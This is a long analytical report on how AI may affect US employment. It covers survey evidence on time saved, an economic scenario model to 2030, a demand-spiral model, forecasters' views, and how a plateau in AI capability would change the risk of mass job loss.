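Workers save about 0.36 hours (22 minutes) for each hour they use AI. If AI use rose by 10 percent of an occupation's working time and employers cut staff to match the time saved, employment in that occupation would fall by about 3.6 percent. Meng and Chen then use data from early 2022 to early 2026 to redo the Budget Lab's comparison of occupations more and less exposed to AI. Employment grew about 1.3 percent more in the more exposed occupations, with a confidence interval from 5 percent less to 7.6 percent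 more.

Dividing the worst case in the interval by the difference in AI use between the groups gives a loss of at most 0.39 for each unit of AI time, slightly above the 0.36 that full conversion of saved time would cause. Full conversion would have left employment in the exposed occupations about 4.6 percent behind, and the data are consistent with a gap of up to 5 percent. A second comparison, with data to early 2025, gives a limit of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35, so neither comparison rules out full conversion.

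The margin is thin, and one variant seemed to exclude full conversion until Meng and Chen repeated its simulation with nearly two million random draws instead of 499. They also chose some of their methods after seeing the results, and they assume that AI use rises in proportion to exposure. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, it seems to rise much less steeply. If so, the two groups being compared would differ less in AI use, and job losses would be even harder to detect.

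If exposed occupations had lost a tenth of their jobs relative to the others by early 2026, this survey comparison would have shown it. But it could have missed losses as large as the time savings that workers report, because those savings are still small.

The Danish data rule out more, because they record who actually adopted AI. Meng and Chen calculate that at most about a third of the time AI saved in Denmark could have turned into lost jobs for young workers at adopting firms. That figure assumes that all users save the same amount of time and that no older workers lost jobs, and it leaves out any hiring freeze common to all firms.

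US surveys will also become more informative if people use AI more. If AI use doubled in every occupation, full conversion would put the exposed occupations about 9 percent behind. An interval still centered near zero and no wider than today's would rule out a gap that large.

### Small effects or late ones

Job losses may stay small. Demirer and colleagues show how much of a gain can disappear at stages people still control, and workers who save time often fill it with other tasks. In Danish workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17 percent of users had taken on entirely new work because of the chatbots, such as checking AI output. Tawil describes a "patient" group of researchers who expect AI to take decades to spread and point out that reliable self-driving cars took more than 20 years to develop.

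Job losses may also come later. The company that He and colleagues studied needed ten months to double its pull requests, even with unlimited budgets and a public target, and most firms have not attempted anything similar. Businesses that bought computers from the 1970s to the 1990s saw returns only after they had retrained staff and reorganized work. Humlum and Vestergaard think AI may be in the same early phase, when firms pay for the changes before they gain from them. If so, job losses could grow for years even without better models. A firm that wants fewer people can start by not replacing those who leave, which would look much like the shortfall in hiring of young workers.

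AI saves at most 2.2 percent of working time, so both accounts predict small job losses today, and the evidence so far does little to show which is right. Layoffs of experienced staff at the firms that use AI most would strongly suggest that larger losses are coming. If AI use doubled and employment in exposed occupations still kept pace with employment in other occupations, it would be much harder to argue that the losses are only delayed.

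## An economic model of modest, substantial and extreme change

The small effects on jobs so far are compatible with very different futures. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three of them to the start of 2030, called modest, substantial and extreme change, but gives no probabilities. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI, though the economists say the views are their own. Outside economists commented on a draft, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse it. One co-author, Charles Jones, has argued separately that AI will add only modestly to growth in the medium term, as Conversable Economist (2026) reports.

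### What goes in

The model treats the economy as a large collection of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. In the model, AI affects only the tasks of cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62 percent of US workers. It doesn't affect the work of everyone else, such as electricians and cooks. The split is crude, since nurses and schoolteachers count as cognitive workers.

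Five inputs describe AI, and the last two in the table describe how hard it is to change jobs.

| Input, value in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Diffusion, the share of those tasks actually done with AI | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Productivity gain on each task done with AI | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
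| Share of AI use that automates a task instead of assisting a worker | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of a job search outside one's own group (1 = as good as inside it) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Share of their extra jobs that growing occupations advertise each month | 10 percent | 25 percent | 50 percent |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of the economy's tasks done with AI: 4, 12 or 30 percent, depending on the scenario. All three scenarios start from 1.4 percent in mid-2026. That starting figure combines usage records from Claude, only one of several AI assistants, with a judgment based on a Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of firms reported using AI in late 2025.

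The starting point may be too low. In the modest scenario, AI saves about 1.2 percent of labor in 2030, but Meng and Chen report that US workers already say it saves them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their working time. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the web page that accompanies the paper, acknowledges that some reviewers thought the modest scenario understated what the data already show. However, the time workers save doesn't always become extra output.

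Change could also exceed the "extreme" scenario, in which AI affects 50 percent of tasks. If AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028, which the AI Futures Project considers quite possible, it could affect 62 percent of tasks in this model.

The assumptions about automation and new work matter as much as those about capability. The net loss of human tasks is roughly:

tasks done with AI × share automated × (1 − new tasks per task automated)

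People lose 1 percent of all tasks in the modest scenario, about 7 percent in the substantial one and 27 percent in the extreme one. AI does 7.5 times as many tasks in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but people lose 27 times as many. Under the modest scenario's assumptions about automation and new work, the loss in the extreme scenario would be only 7.5 percent.

### Why complementary tasks limit the gains

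Korinek and colleagues add up the tasks with a standard production function:

Y = (Σ ω^(1/σ) × y^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, y is the amount produced of each task, and ω is that task's share of spending before AI. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 0.5. This makes tasks complements, so more of one is a poor replacement for another. A hospital that automates its discharge letters still needs someone to bathe the patients, and producing more letters would not reduce that need.

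Suppose AI multiplies the output of some tasks by g, those tasks have a share s of spending, and nothing else changes. With σ at 0.5, total output becomes:

1 / (s/g + 1 − s)

If AI doubles the output of tasks that make up 30 percent of spending, total output rises by 18 percent. If it makes those tasks unlimited and free, total output rises by only 43 percent, because the tasks that make up the other 70 percent limit it. The full model allows larger gains, since workers and capital can move to the tasks that have become scarce.

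The same complementarity protects jobs. In the extreme scenario, AI takes over about 43 percent of cognitive workers' tasks, but cognitive employment falls by only half as much. A richer economy needs more of the tasks that people still do, including cognitive ones.

Economists' published estimates of the elasticity range from below one to above one. Jones and Christopher Tonetti assumed an even lower value in an earlier paper. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, that paper forecast that output would be only 4 percent higher by 2040. Coey attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to such "weak links".

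### How displaced workers find other jobs, or don't

Each month in the model, firms decide how many cognitive workers they want at current pay. If they have too many, they first leave positions empty when people quit, and they lay people off only if that isn't enough. Meanwhile, the rest of the economy needs more workers. For example, faster design and permitting could lead to more construction projects, and so more work for electricians.

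People who lose a cognitive job can search in both groups, but retraining from, say, software engineer to electrician takes time. In normal times, about one in seven people who find a job switch groups, which implies that searching outside one's own group is 17 percent as effective as searching inside it. Korinek and colleagues assume lower values in the two harsher scenarios. Unemployed managers and professionals leave cognitive work less often than sales and office staff do, and switching would presumably be harder still if many people tried it at once. They also assume that growing occupations advertise their new jobs faster in those scenarios, which partly offsets the harder search. There is little evidence for the size of either adjustment, because AI has not yet displaced enough workers to measure them.

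Unemployment rises by the number of people who have left cognitive occupations and not yet found other work. In the substantial scenario, about 25 of every 1,000 workers have left cognitive jobs by 2030, and 18 of them have found work elsewhere. In the extreme scenario, roughly 130 have left and only about 50 have found other work.

How quickly pay adjusts determines whether cognitive workers lose income through lower wages or through unemployment. The main scenarios assume that cognitive pay closes half the gap to its market-clearing level each year, and the paper also tests other speeds. These are the results for the extreme scenario, with wages compared to the same year without AI:

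| Share of the pay gap that closes each year | Cognitive wage | Cognitive unemployment | Overall unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, immediately | −42.2 percent | 2.6 percent | 3.1 percent |
| Half | −11.5 percent | 17.9 percent | 11.9 percent |
| A quarter | −2.9 percent | 21.7 percent | 13.9 percent |
| A tenth | +2.8 percent | 24.0 percent | 15.2 percent |

Low unemployment would therefore not prove that AI was doing little harm to workers. The model also understates the cost of switching, because it assumes that anyone who moves to a new group immediately earns that group's full wage. In practice, displaced workers who find new jobs typically earn 10 to 20 percent less than before.

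### Results for 2030

| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | 0 | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32.4 percent |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0 percent | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Labor share of income | 60.0 percent | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | 0 | +0.4 percent | −0.3 percent | −11.5 percent |
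| Other wages, compared with no AI | 0 | +1.1 percent | +5.9 percent | +33.6 percent |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5 percent | −3.9 percent | −21.5 percent |
| Cognitive unemployment | 2.9 percent | 2.9 percent | 4.5 percent | 17.9 percent |
| Overall unemployment | 3.8 percent | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |

The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. In the substantial scenario it falls by about four percentage points, almost as much as in the four decades after 1980, but unemployment stays within its normal historical range. In the extreme scenario, unemployment rises above the peak of slightly under 10 percent that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Total labor income barely changes, so nearly all the additional income goes to owners of capital.

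The US economy has not grown by 15 percent in a year since the Second World War. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet on whether US output per person will grow by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. Three people staked $60,000 on yes, and the economist Ben Moll and a partner staked $240,000 on no. At those odds, the yes side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. Under the extreme scenario, the yes side would win about four years early.

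It would also take an enormous amount of capital. The model has about $3.50 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, so the extra capital in 2030 would be worth nearly $3 trillion in the modest scenario, $16 trillion in the substantial one and $66 trillion in the extreme one. If analysts' forecasts are right, the hyperscalers will spend a little over $4 trillion from 2026 through 2029. Other firms will invest too, and each dollar will buy better chips every year, but the extreme scenario would still need far more investment than anyone has announced.

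Korinek and colleagues also test what happens if capital is harder to expand. In the extreme scenario, if the supply of capital is only a third as responsive as usual, GDP rises by 21 percent instead of 32, and the average wage ends up 9 percent below its level without AI instead of 10 percent above it. Machines take over the same tasks, but there are fewer of them, so their owners earn higher returns and workers have less capital to work with. The test probably exaggerates the harm to workers because it keeps AI use fixed, whereas a real chip shortage would also slow the spread of AI.

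### Small differences before 2028

Almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. The scenarios share a starting point, and capability and diffusion each follow an S-curve that rises slowly at first. The paper's curves imply these shares of the economy's tasks done with AI:

| Date | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4 percent | 1.4 percent | 1.4 percent |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2 percent | 3.9 percent | 7.4 percent |
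| Start of 2029 | 3.0 percent | 7.1 percent | 17 percent |
| Start of 2030 | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |

In the extreme scenario, nearly four fifths of the increase comes in 2028 and 2029. Stable employment figures at the end of 2027 would therefore be weak evidence about 2030. Direct measures of AI use would be more informative, because by then AI use in the extreme scenario is more than three times that in the modest one. Diffusion is a separate input from capability, so AI use could keep rising even if capability stopped improving.

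Company adoption of AI has recently been slow. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, reports that the share of businesses paying for AI rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August, to 56.1 percent, according to an index from the payments firm Ramp. The index counts firms, not tasks, so it would not change if a company went from one chatbot subscription to hundreds of agents.

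### What 10,980 Americans expect

In August 2026, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed a representative sample of 10,980 US adults for the paper. It asked when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine business emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. It also asked how widely people would use AI, whether AI would work alone, how much time it would save, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

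Fifty-two percent of respondents think AI will be able to run a small online business without any staff by 2030. Thirty-nine percent say it will be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize by then, and 40 percent say it never will. The median respondent expects AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expects people to use it for only 40 percent of what it can do. The median respondent also thinks a displaced worker would need about eight months to find a new job, compared with three in normal times.

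Korinek and colleagues then ran each person's answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI and overall unemployment of 4.6 percent. For the middle half of respondents, the model's GDP gains ranged from 3 to 19 percent. About a tenth held views in line with the extreme scenario, according to Anthropic's web page.

Nobody in the survey forecast those outcomes, though. Only 3,259 people answered all the questions used in the calculation, and for everything the survey didn't cover, such as how many new tasks AI creates, Korinek and colleagues used the substantial scenario's values. The results also depended heavily on wording. Asked how much of their own working time would go to tasks that AI could do equally well by 2030, cognitive workers gave a median answer of 27 percent, while the list of eight tasks implied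 71 percent. With the lower figure, AI could affect only about 17 percent of the economy's tasks, less than in the modest scenario.

### Robots, research and financial crises

The model stops at 2030 largely because it leaves out rapid advances in robotics. Its most favorable result depends on that omission. In the extreme scenario, wages outside cognitive work rise by a third because those jobs are safe from automation and workers are slow to move into them. If robots could do warehouse work or cleaning, wages there would rise less and displaced office workers would have fewer jobs to move into. But some reviewers questioned whether occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all.

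The model includes almost no feedback from research. AI raises GDP, and a larger GDP pays for more research, which produces new ideas. But even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. In the model, physical work still limits research, and new ideas don't make AI more capable. Korinek and colleagues call this research effect a likely lower bound. They treat any self-improvement by AI as already included in the gain per task, so representing strong feedback would require inputs closer to the extreme scenario or beyond it. According to Anthropic's web page, that scenario would probably require self-improving AI and rapid adoption by businesses.

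The model also omits financial crises, even though the investment behind these scenarios relies heavily on debt. A crash could cause unemployment in the modest scenario as easily as in the extreme one. Mass job losses could also cause a crash if they hit well-paid people with large mortgages.

The most serious omission is demand. Output in the model depends only on what the economy can produce, and Nolan points out that the model does not account for whether anyone can afford to buy that output. People who lose their jobs spend less, which could put others out of work. In the other direction, the model leaves out the extra demand from building data centers.

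### The displacement spiral

The March 2026 first version of Meng and Chen's *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* focuses on the demand lost when firms replace workers with AI. Displaced workers spend less, which reduces sales and profits, so firms cut costs by replacing more workers.

Whether this spiral fades or reinforces itself depends on how fast AI capability grows, how quickly it spreads through firms, and how much new work appears for people. In the model, if capability grows by 5 percent a year, new tasks roughly balance the lost ones. At 20 percent, tasks are lost faster than new ones appear, and consumption falls by 5 to 12 percent over ten years without government action. For comparison, US consumption fell by 5 percent in the recession of 2007–2009. GDP might still rise in that case, because AI would be producing more while households bought less.

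The spiral works because workers spend more of their income than owners of capital do. The paper assumes that workers spend 85 cents of each dollar and owners 15:

consumption share of GDP = 0.85 × labor share + 0.15 × capital share

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, this formula would lower consumption from 57 to 47 percent of GDP. People would still consume about 8 percent more than without AI, but output would be 32 percent larger. Investment would have to absorb most of the difference. It could while companies were racing to build data centers, but if investors lost confidence, the economy would suddenly produce far more than people and companies wanted to buy. The formula is pessimistic, though, because it assumes that owners spend less of each extra dollar than the 30 to 40 cents found in other studies.

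In this account, the problem is worse because the highest-earning fifth of households do about 59 percent of the spending and work in the jobs most exposed to AI. Defaults on their debts could then spread the damage. In the paper's calculations, a permanent 20 percent pay cut raises the yearly risk of default from about 2 to 18 percent for a borrower whose income is 1.5 times their debt payments. A general crisis would require many such borrowers with no way to renegotiate their loans. Evidence so far doesn't show this pattern, since the pay slowdown in the Apollo study spared the highest earners.

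In 2,000 simulations with varying assumptions, about 14 percent ended with a shortfall in demand of more than 30 percent. In the median simulation, new work absorbed the displaced workers. The 14 percent isn't a forecast, because it depends on the input ranges Meng and Chen chose. They based their range for capability growth on METR's work, but METR's time horizon was growing more than threefold a year at the time, and it isn't clear how they got from that to 20 percent. The strength of the feedback is also an estimate, based on past episodes of automation. In November, Meng and Chen replaced this version with their study of what the employment data can rule out, which contains no spiral.

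The two models still complement each other. Korinek and colleagues show how many workers might have to move, and the spiral shows how a fall in spending could turn that move into a depression. Moll, who helped review the Anthropic model, uses demand to argue for slower growth instead. According to Nolan, Moll thinks a growth explosion would need record-breaking adoption, AI that improves itself, no major cyber incidents, continued spending on whatever AI makes cheap, and enough demand for all the new output. If demand failed early enough, firms would have less reason to keep investing in AI.

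### Acemoglu's much smaller estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital, by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who won a Nobel prize in 2024, uses nearly the same rule as Korinek and colleagues:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving per task

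Acemoglu wrote in Fortune (2024) that AI could meaningfully affect 4.6 percent of tasks within a decade. Together, the two figures imply an average cost saving of about 14 percent. The estimate drops below 0.53 percent after allowing for harder tasks, where success depends on context and AI has no clear measure of a good result to learn from.

Acemoglu's position had barely changed by June 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, reports his newer forecast as about 5 percent of tasks and a 1 to 1.5 percent rise in GDP. The modest scenario has similar figures, 4 percent of tasks and a 1.6 percent rise in GDP, but reaches them by 2030 instead of over a decade.

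Acemoglu's estimate now looks low because AI agents can do far longer tasks than the systems behind the early evidence. Current use may also make it look low. If all the time that US workers say AI saves them became output, productivity would already be about 0.8 to 1.3 percent higher, more than Acemoglu expected in ten years. Little of that gain is visible yet, which supports the view that savings on easy tasks don't add up to much. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and he doubts that AGI is near.

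## How a plateau would change the risk of mass job loss

A plateau would make severe job losses much less likely, but it would do less to prevent the moderate losses that many economists already expect. For losses to be severe, AI has to become good at a wide range of work, firms have to adopt it quickly, and too little new work has to appear. A plateau would make the first condition less likely. Moderate losses can happen if more firms start using the AI that already exists.

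### Adding up the two paths

The chance of severe displacement is a weighted sum:

P(severe) = P(plateau) × P(severe if plateau) + P(no plateau) × P(severe if no plateau)

Nobody can measure these inputs, so the numbers are only illustrative. Suppose AI displaces either 20 percent of workers within five years, which counts as severe, or 4 percent. Suppose also that the chance of the severe outcome is 20 percent without a plateau and 4 percent with one. Average displacement is then 7.2 percent of workers without a plateau and 4.6 percent with one. In this example, the plateau cuts the chance of severe displacement by 80 percent but average displacement by only 36 percent.

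| Probability of a plateau | Chance of severe displacement | Average displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 20 percent | 7.2 percent |
| 30 percent | 15.2 percent | 6.4 percent |
| 60 percent | 10.4 percent | 5.7 percent |
| 90 percent | 5.6 percent | 4.9 percent |
| 100 percent | 4 percent | 4.6 percent |

Raising the probability of a plateau from 30 to 60 percent lowers the chance of severe displacement by about a third, but lowers average displacement by only about an eighth. Even if a plateau is 90 percent likely, the 10 percent chance of no plateau accounts for more than a third of the risk of severe displacement.

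The contrast is this large because the example assumes a moderate loss of 4 percent on both paths. If a plateau also halved that loss to 2 percent, average displacement would fall by 62 percent, much closer to the 80 percent cut in severe risk.

### What forecasters expect if AI stalls

Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* combines predictions from an online community of forecasters, including predictions of US employment if AI benchmarks stagnated, with AI staying at roughly its 2026 level. The first two rows of this table show their forecasts on December 5, 2026. The last two rows are rough estimates that assume the lower half of each forecast follows a bell curve.

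| US employment in 2035 compared with 2025 | All forecasts | If AI benchmarks stagnate |
|---|---|---|
| Median | −2.2 percent | +0.7 percent |
| 25th percentile | −11.3 percent | −5.2 percent |
| Chance of a fall of at least 11.3 percent | 25 percent | About 8 percent |
| Chance of a fall of at least 20 percent | About 9 percent | About 1 percent |

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment will grow by about 3 percent over a decade. The median forecast is 5.2 percentage points lower, and stagnation would close slightly more than half of that gap. Stagnation would also cut the chance of an 11 percent fall in employment by two thirds and the chance of a 20 percent fall by about nine tenths. The nine-tenths figure depends heavily on the assumed bell curve, because real forecasts often give extreme outcomes more weight than a bell curve does.

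Another weakness of the comparison is that 61 people answered the general question and 48 answered the one about stagnation. The general forecasts also include some chance of stagnation, so the gap between stagnation and continued progress should be wider than the table shows. One professional forecaster quoted by Metaculus expects the effects of a stalled AI to be "wide and shallow", with the labor market absorbing most of them.

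For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists to forecast the effects of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The study, a joint project with the Forecasting Research Institute, ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Its main measure of employment is the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6 percent in early 2025. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* gives the forecast for moderate progress.

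| AI progress by 2030 | Probability, according to economists | Median forecast of participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6 percent | 59.2 percent |
| Moderate | 47.4 percent | 57.0 percent |
| Rapid | 14.0 percent | 55.0 percent |

Economists expect labor force participation in 2030 to be 61.5 percent if AI progress is slow and 59.3 percent if it is rapid, a gap of 2.2 points. By 2050, the gap grows to 4.2 points, or about 11 million people. Their overall forecast for 2050 is 58.3 percent, and learning that progress would be slow would raise it by only 0.9 points, or about 2.4 million people.

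AI still improves in the slow-progress scenario of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. By 2030, it would be able to do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, as cheaply and reliably as people do. Agents may already be close to that, at least in software. In the rapid scenario, AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots could do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people.

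Most of the economists' uncertainty is about the rapid scenario. If progress is rapid, their combined forecasts imply about a 14 percent chance that participation will fall below 45 percent by 2050, which would mean tens of millions of people had left the workforce. They also give the rapid scenario itself a 14 percent probability, so it adds about two percentage points to the overall chance of that outcome. Karger and colleagues did not ask for a comparable range under slow progress, so we can't tell from the survey how much of the extreme risk would remain. Participation also doesn't fall when people lose a job and keep looking for another.

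The economists disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how quickly it will arrive. Even if they all knew whether a plateau was coming, their long-run employment forecasts would still differ widely.

### Why displacement continues after capability stops

Suppose AI can do 20 percent of the economy's tasks, and firms use it for 30 percent of those. AI then does 6 percent of all tasks. If adoption rises to 80 percent, that share grows to 16 percent without any improvement in AI. If AI also improves enough to do 50 percent of tasks, the share reaches 40 percent. A complete plateau in AI capability would therefore prevent 24 points of the 34-point increase, but the other 10 could still happen.

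Over ten years, that is one additional percentage point of tasks a year with a full stop, compared with 3.4 points without one. Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs estimated in a June 2026 podcast from the bank that the United States creates about 30 million jobs a year and loses 29 million. If automating each percentage point of tasks eliminated 1 percent of jobs, automation would add about 1.7 million lost jobs a year with a full stop and 5.7 million without one, raising normal job losses by 6 percent and 20 percent respectively. The true figures should be lower, because firms often use automation to produce more with the same staff.

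Jobs can take years to disappear even when the technology that replaces them is ready. Patrick Molgaard, a professional forecaster for Metaculus, points out that employment of photographic process workers halved between 2010 and 2015, although digital photography had already made most of the work obsolete. Molgaard expects new companies built around AI to take several years to displace the old ones in many industries.

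Firms may never automate some tasks. Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher who spoke on the same Goldman Sachs podcast, notes that a capable model still needs the right information, such as private medical records, and has to cost less than the work it replaces. Firms automated only a fraction of the routine tasks that computers could plausibly have taken over in the 1980s. Adoption of 80 percent is therefore an assumption, and large firms will probably reach it long before small ones.

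Falling prices would make more tasks worth automating. The median OpenAI researcher's agents cost roughly $50 per hour of running time at 2026 list prices. If prices fell in line with the 1.5-fold yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar, the same agent hour would cost about $15 after three years and less than $7 after five. If better software also halved the computing needed each year, the price would drop below $2 in three years. An employer who could save $20 of labor with each agent hour would lose money at $50 but come out ahead at any of the lower prices.

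These projections start from one current price, and another rise in chip rents, like the one in early 2026, could delay the decline. But a plateau could also push prices down, because developers that could no longer offer better models would have to compete on cost. Forecasters cited in Metaculus' *What will the percent change in the US employment levels be* expect that within a few years, a model equivalent to Claude Opus 4.6 will run cheaply for hours. They also expect people to find better ways to use existing models, such as giving them better tools.

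### Are today's models already enough?

Some of the strongest evidence that existing models could replace skilled labor comes from scientific research. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of ordinary coding agents a description of a field, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to make useful progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. Some of the results came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been on public sale for almost two months.

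Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, and conclude that agents can already do much of the routine theoretical research in such fields. They estimate that a full review would take them months. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46 percent of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. Research groups that relied on agents would therefore still need many people to check the agents' work. Theoretical research also employs few people, and a computer can check some of its results more easily than it can check how a customer complaint or an insurance claim was handled.

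Goldman Sachs estimates in *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) that AI could automate tasks that take up 25 percent of all US working hours. But Briggs expects far fewer job losses. In his October forecast, reported in Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026), AI displaces up to 9 percent of workers, and slower hiring reduces employment by another 3 percent. The forecast assumes that AI eventually raises productivity by 15 percent.

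Acemoglu is more skeptical of mass job loss in the next few years. He told Goldman Sachs that he expects net job losses of less than 2 to 4 percent within five years. He considers customer service and back-office staff the most vulnerable. They number eight or nine million, or about 5 percent of US workers. He thinks most employers still lack reliable, easy-to-use software built on the models. Software companies could keep building such products after a plateau, so the current lack of them would mainly delay job losses. He expects larger losses over 10 to 15 years if companies keep investing in AI that replaces workers.

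Thompson's research suggests that if AI stopped improving now, it would be partly useful in many jobs but able to take over few of them completely. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) uses thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on real tasks and finds that AI tends to improve gradually across many kinds of work, instead of suddenly mastering a few.

Today's models could plausibly displace several percent of workers over a decade. Displacing 20 percent within five years would require firms to automate four fifths of the hours that Goldman Sachs considers automatable and cut a matching number of jobs. The evidence on adoption so far makes that very unlikely.

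### What extra time buys

The same number of displaced workers causes less unemployment if the losses are spread over more years. If people lose their jobs at a steady rate, then:

extra unemployment = share of workers displaced each year × years needed to find a new job

The table applies the formula to Briggs's 9 percent and assumes an eight-month job search, the median expectation in the Morning Consult survey. The last column shows the effect if a crowded job market doubles the search time.

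| Period over which AI displaces 9 percent of workers | Extra unemployment, eight-month search | Extra unemployment, 16-month search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 5 years | 1.2 points | 2.4 points |
| 3 years | 2 points | 4 points |

Briggs similarly expects unemployment to rise by less than one percentage point in any year if the displacement takes a decade. Displacement that happened twice as fast could do more than twice the harm, because more people would be competing for the same vacancies. Extra unemployment is almost seven times as high in the bottom right of the table as in the top left, although the number of displaced workers is the same.

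Retirement can reduce layoffs. If a career lasts about 40 years, roughly 2.5 percent of workers retire each year, and an occupation could shrink by about 12 percent in five years or 22 percent in ten without dismissing anyone. The harm would fall more on young people, because employers would not be hiring replacements. A plateau would give students more time to choose other fields before spending years training for a shrinking one. Without a plateau, they would have to guess what AI will be able to do by the time they graduate.

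Retraining also works better when AI's abilities stay fairly stable, because a new occupation has to remain safe from automation long enough to justify the training. Karger and colleagues cite a study finding that a US program for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade shortened unemployment by nearly four months on average and raised participants' total earnings by more than $18,000. Without help, many displaced workers end up in lower-skilled jobs. Fortune (2026) reports Goldman's finding that people displaced by technology tend to move into more routine jobs that need fewer analytical and social skills. People displaced between ages 25 and 35 also accumulate less wealth, largely because they buy homes later.

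New kinds of work take the longest to appear. Goldman Sachs estimates that about 60 percent of US workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940, but that change took more than 80 years. Briggs calculates that creating jobs 5 percent faster would add 1.5 million jobs a year, enough over a decade to absorb the 15 million people AI displaces. If the displacement took only three years, job creation would have to speed up by about 17 percent. Acemoglu warns that no economic law makes new jobs match lost ones. Since 1980, the US economy has created fewer jobs for people without a college degree than it did before.

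### A stop, a delay or a reliability problem

The earlier example, in which AI does 6 percent of tasks today, can also show how different kinds of plateau would affect workers. In this version, a slowdown means AI and its adoption take 20 years to reach the level they would otherwise reach in 10. A reliability stall means AI attempts more kinds of work, but people still have to check and correct it, and doing so takes 60 percent of the time the task used to take.

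| Path | Tasks done with AI after ten years | Labor saved after ten years, as a share of all work |
|---|---|---|
| No plateau | 40 percent | 40 percent |
| Full stop | 16 percent | 16 percent |
| Slowdown | 23 percent | 23 percent |
| Reliability stall | 40 percent | 16 percent |

A full stop in capability gains would protect jobs the longest, but how much it protects them depends on when it happens. If AI kept improving until the end of 2028 and could do 35 percent of tasks by then, 80 percent adoption would eventually automate 28 percent of tasks. A plateau in 2028 would still rule out the 40 percent outcome, but it would allow much more displacement than a plateau in 2026.

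The slowdown halves the number of people displaced each year, and so roughly halves the extra unemployment, but the same number of people eventually have to change jobs. The slower pace helps a lot if the danger is a sudden surge of unemployment. It helps less if AI permanently lowers the demand for human labor, because demand would fall by the same amount ten years later.

The reliability stall saves firms only as much labor as the full stop, but it protects jobs less securely. By the time it ended, firms would already have bought the systems, connected them to company data and reorganized work around them. If a later model made checking unnecessary, they could save the remaining 24 points of labor without first going through a slow adoption process. Low job losses during a reliability stall would therefore be weak evidence that jobs were safe in the long run. OpenAI's agents already show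 something like this stall, since they have improved much more at completing long tasks half the time than at completing short ones dependably.

### When the plateau itself costs jobs

A plateau could disappoint the investors funding the AI boom. Companies would then cancel data centers, share prices would fall, and households and businesses would spend less. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) warns that lower expectations for AI profits could reduce investment and cause an abrupt market correction, even if AI raises productivity. FNNews (2026) reports the fund's January estimate that a fall in AI investment and technology shares could take 0.4 percentage points off global growth that year.

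The direct losses in construction would be small compared with the whole labor market. Goldman Sachs found that construction jobs exposed to the data-center boom had grown by 216,000 since 2022, a little over 0.1 percent of US workers. Losses in financial markets could do more damage. NPR's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026) cites a J.P. Morgan analysis that attributes about two thirds of the rise in the S&P 500 since early 2024 to 42 AI-related companies. The dot-com crash caused only a fairly mild recession, partly because that boom relied less on debt than this one does.

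Many jobs lost in a recession return when spending recovers, but higher spending alone won't bring back jobs lost to automation. A builder who loses work when a data center is canceled might later build housing, while a clerk whose employer has automated the work needs a new occupation.

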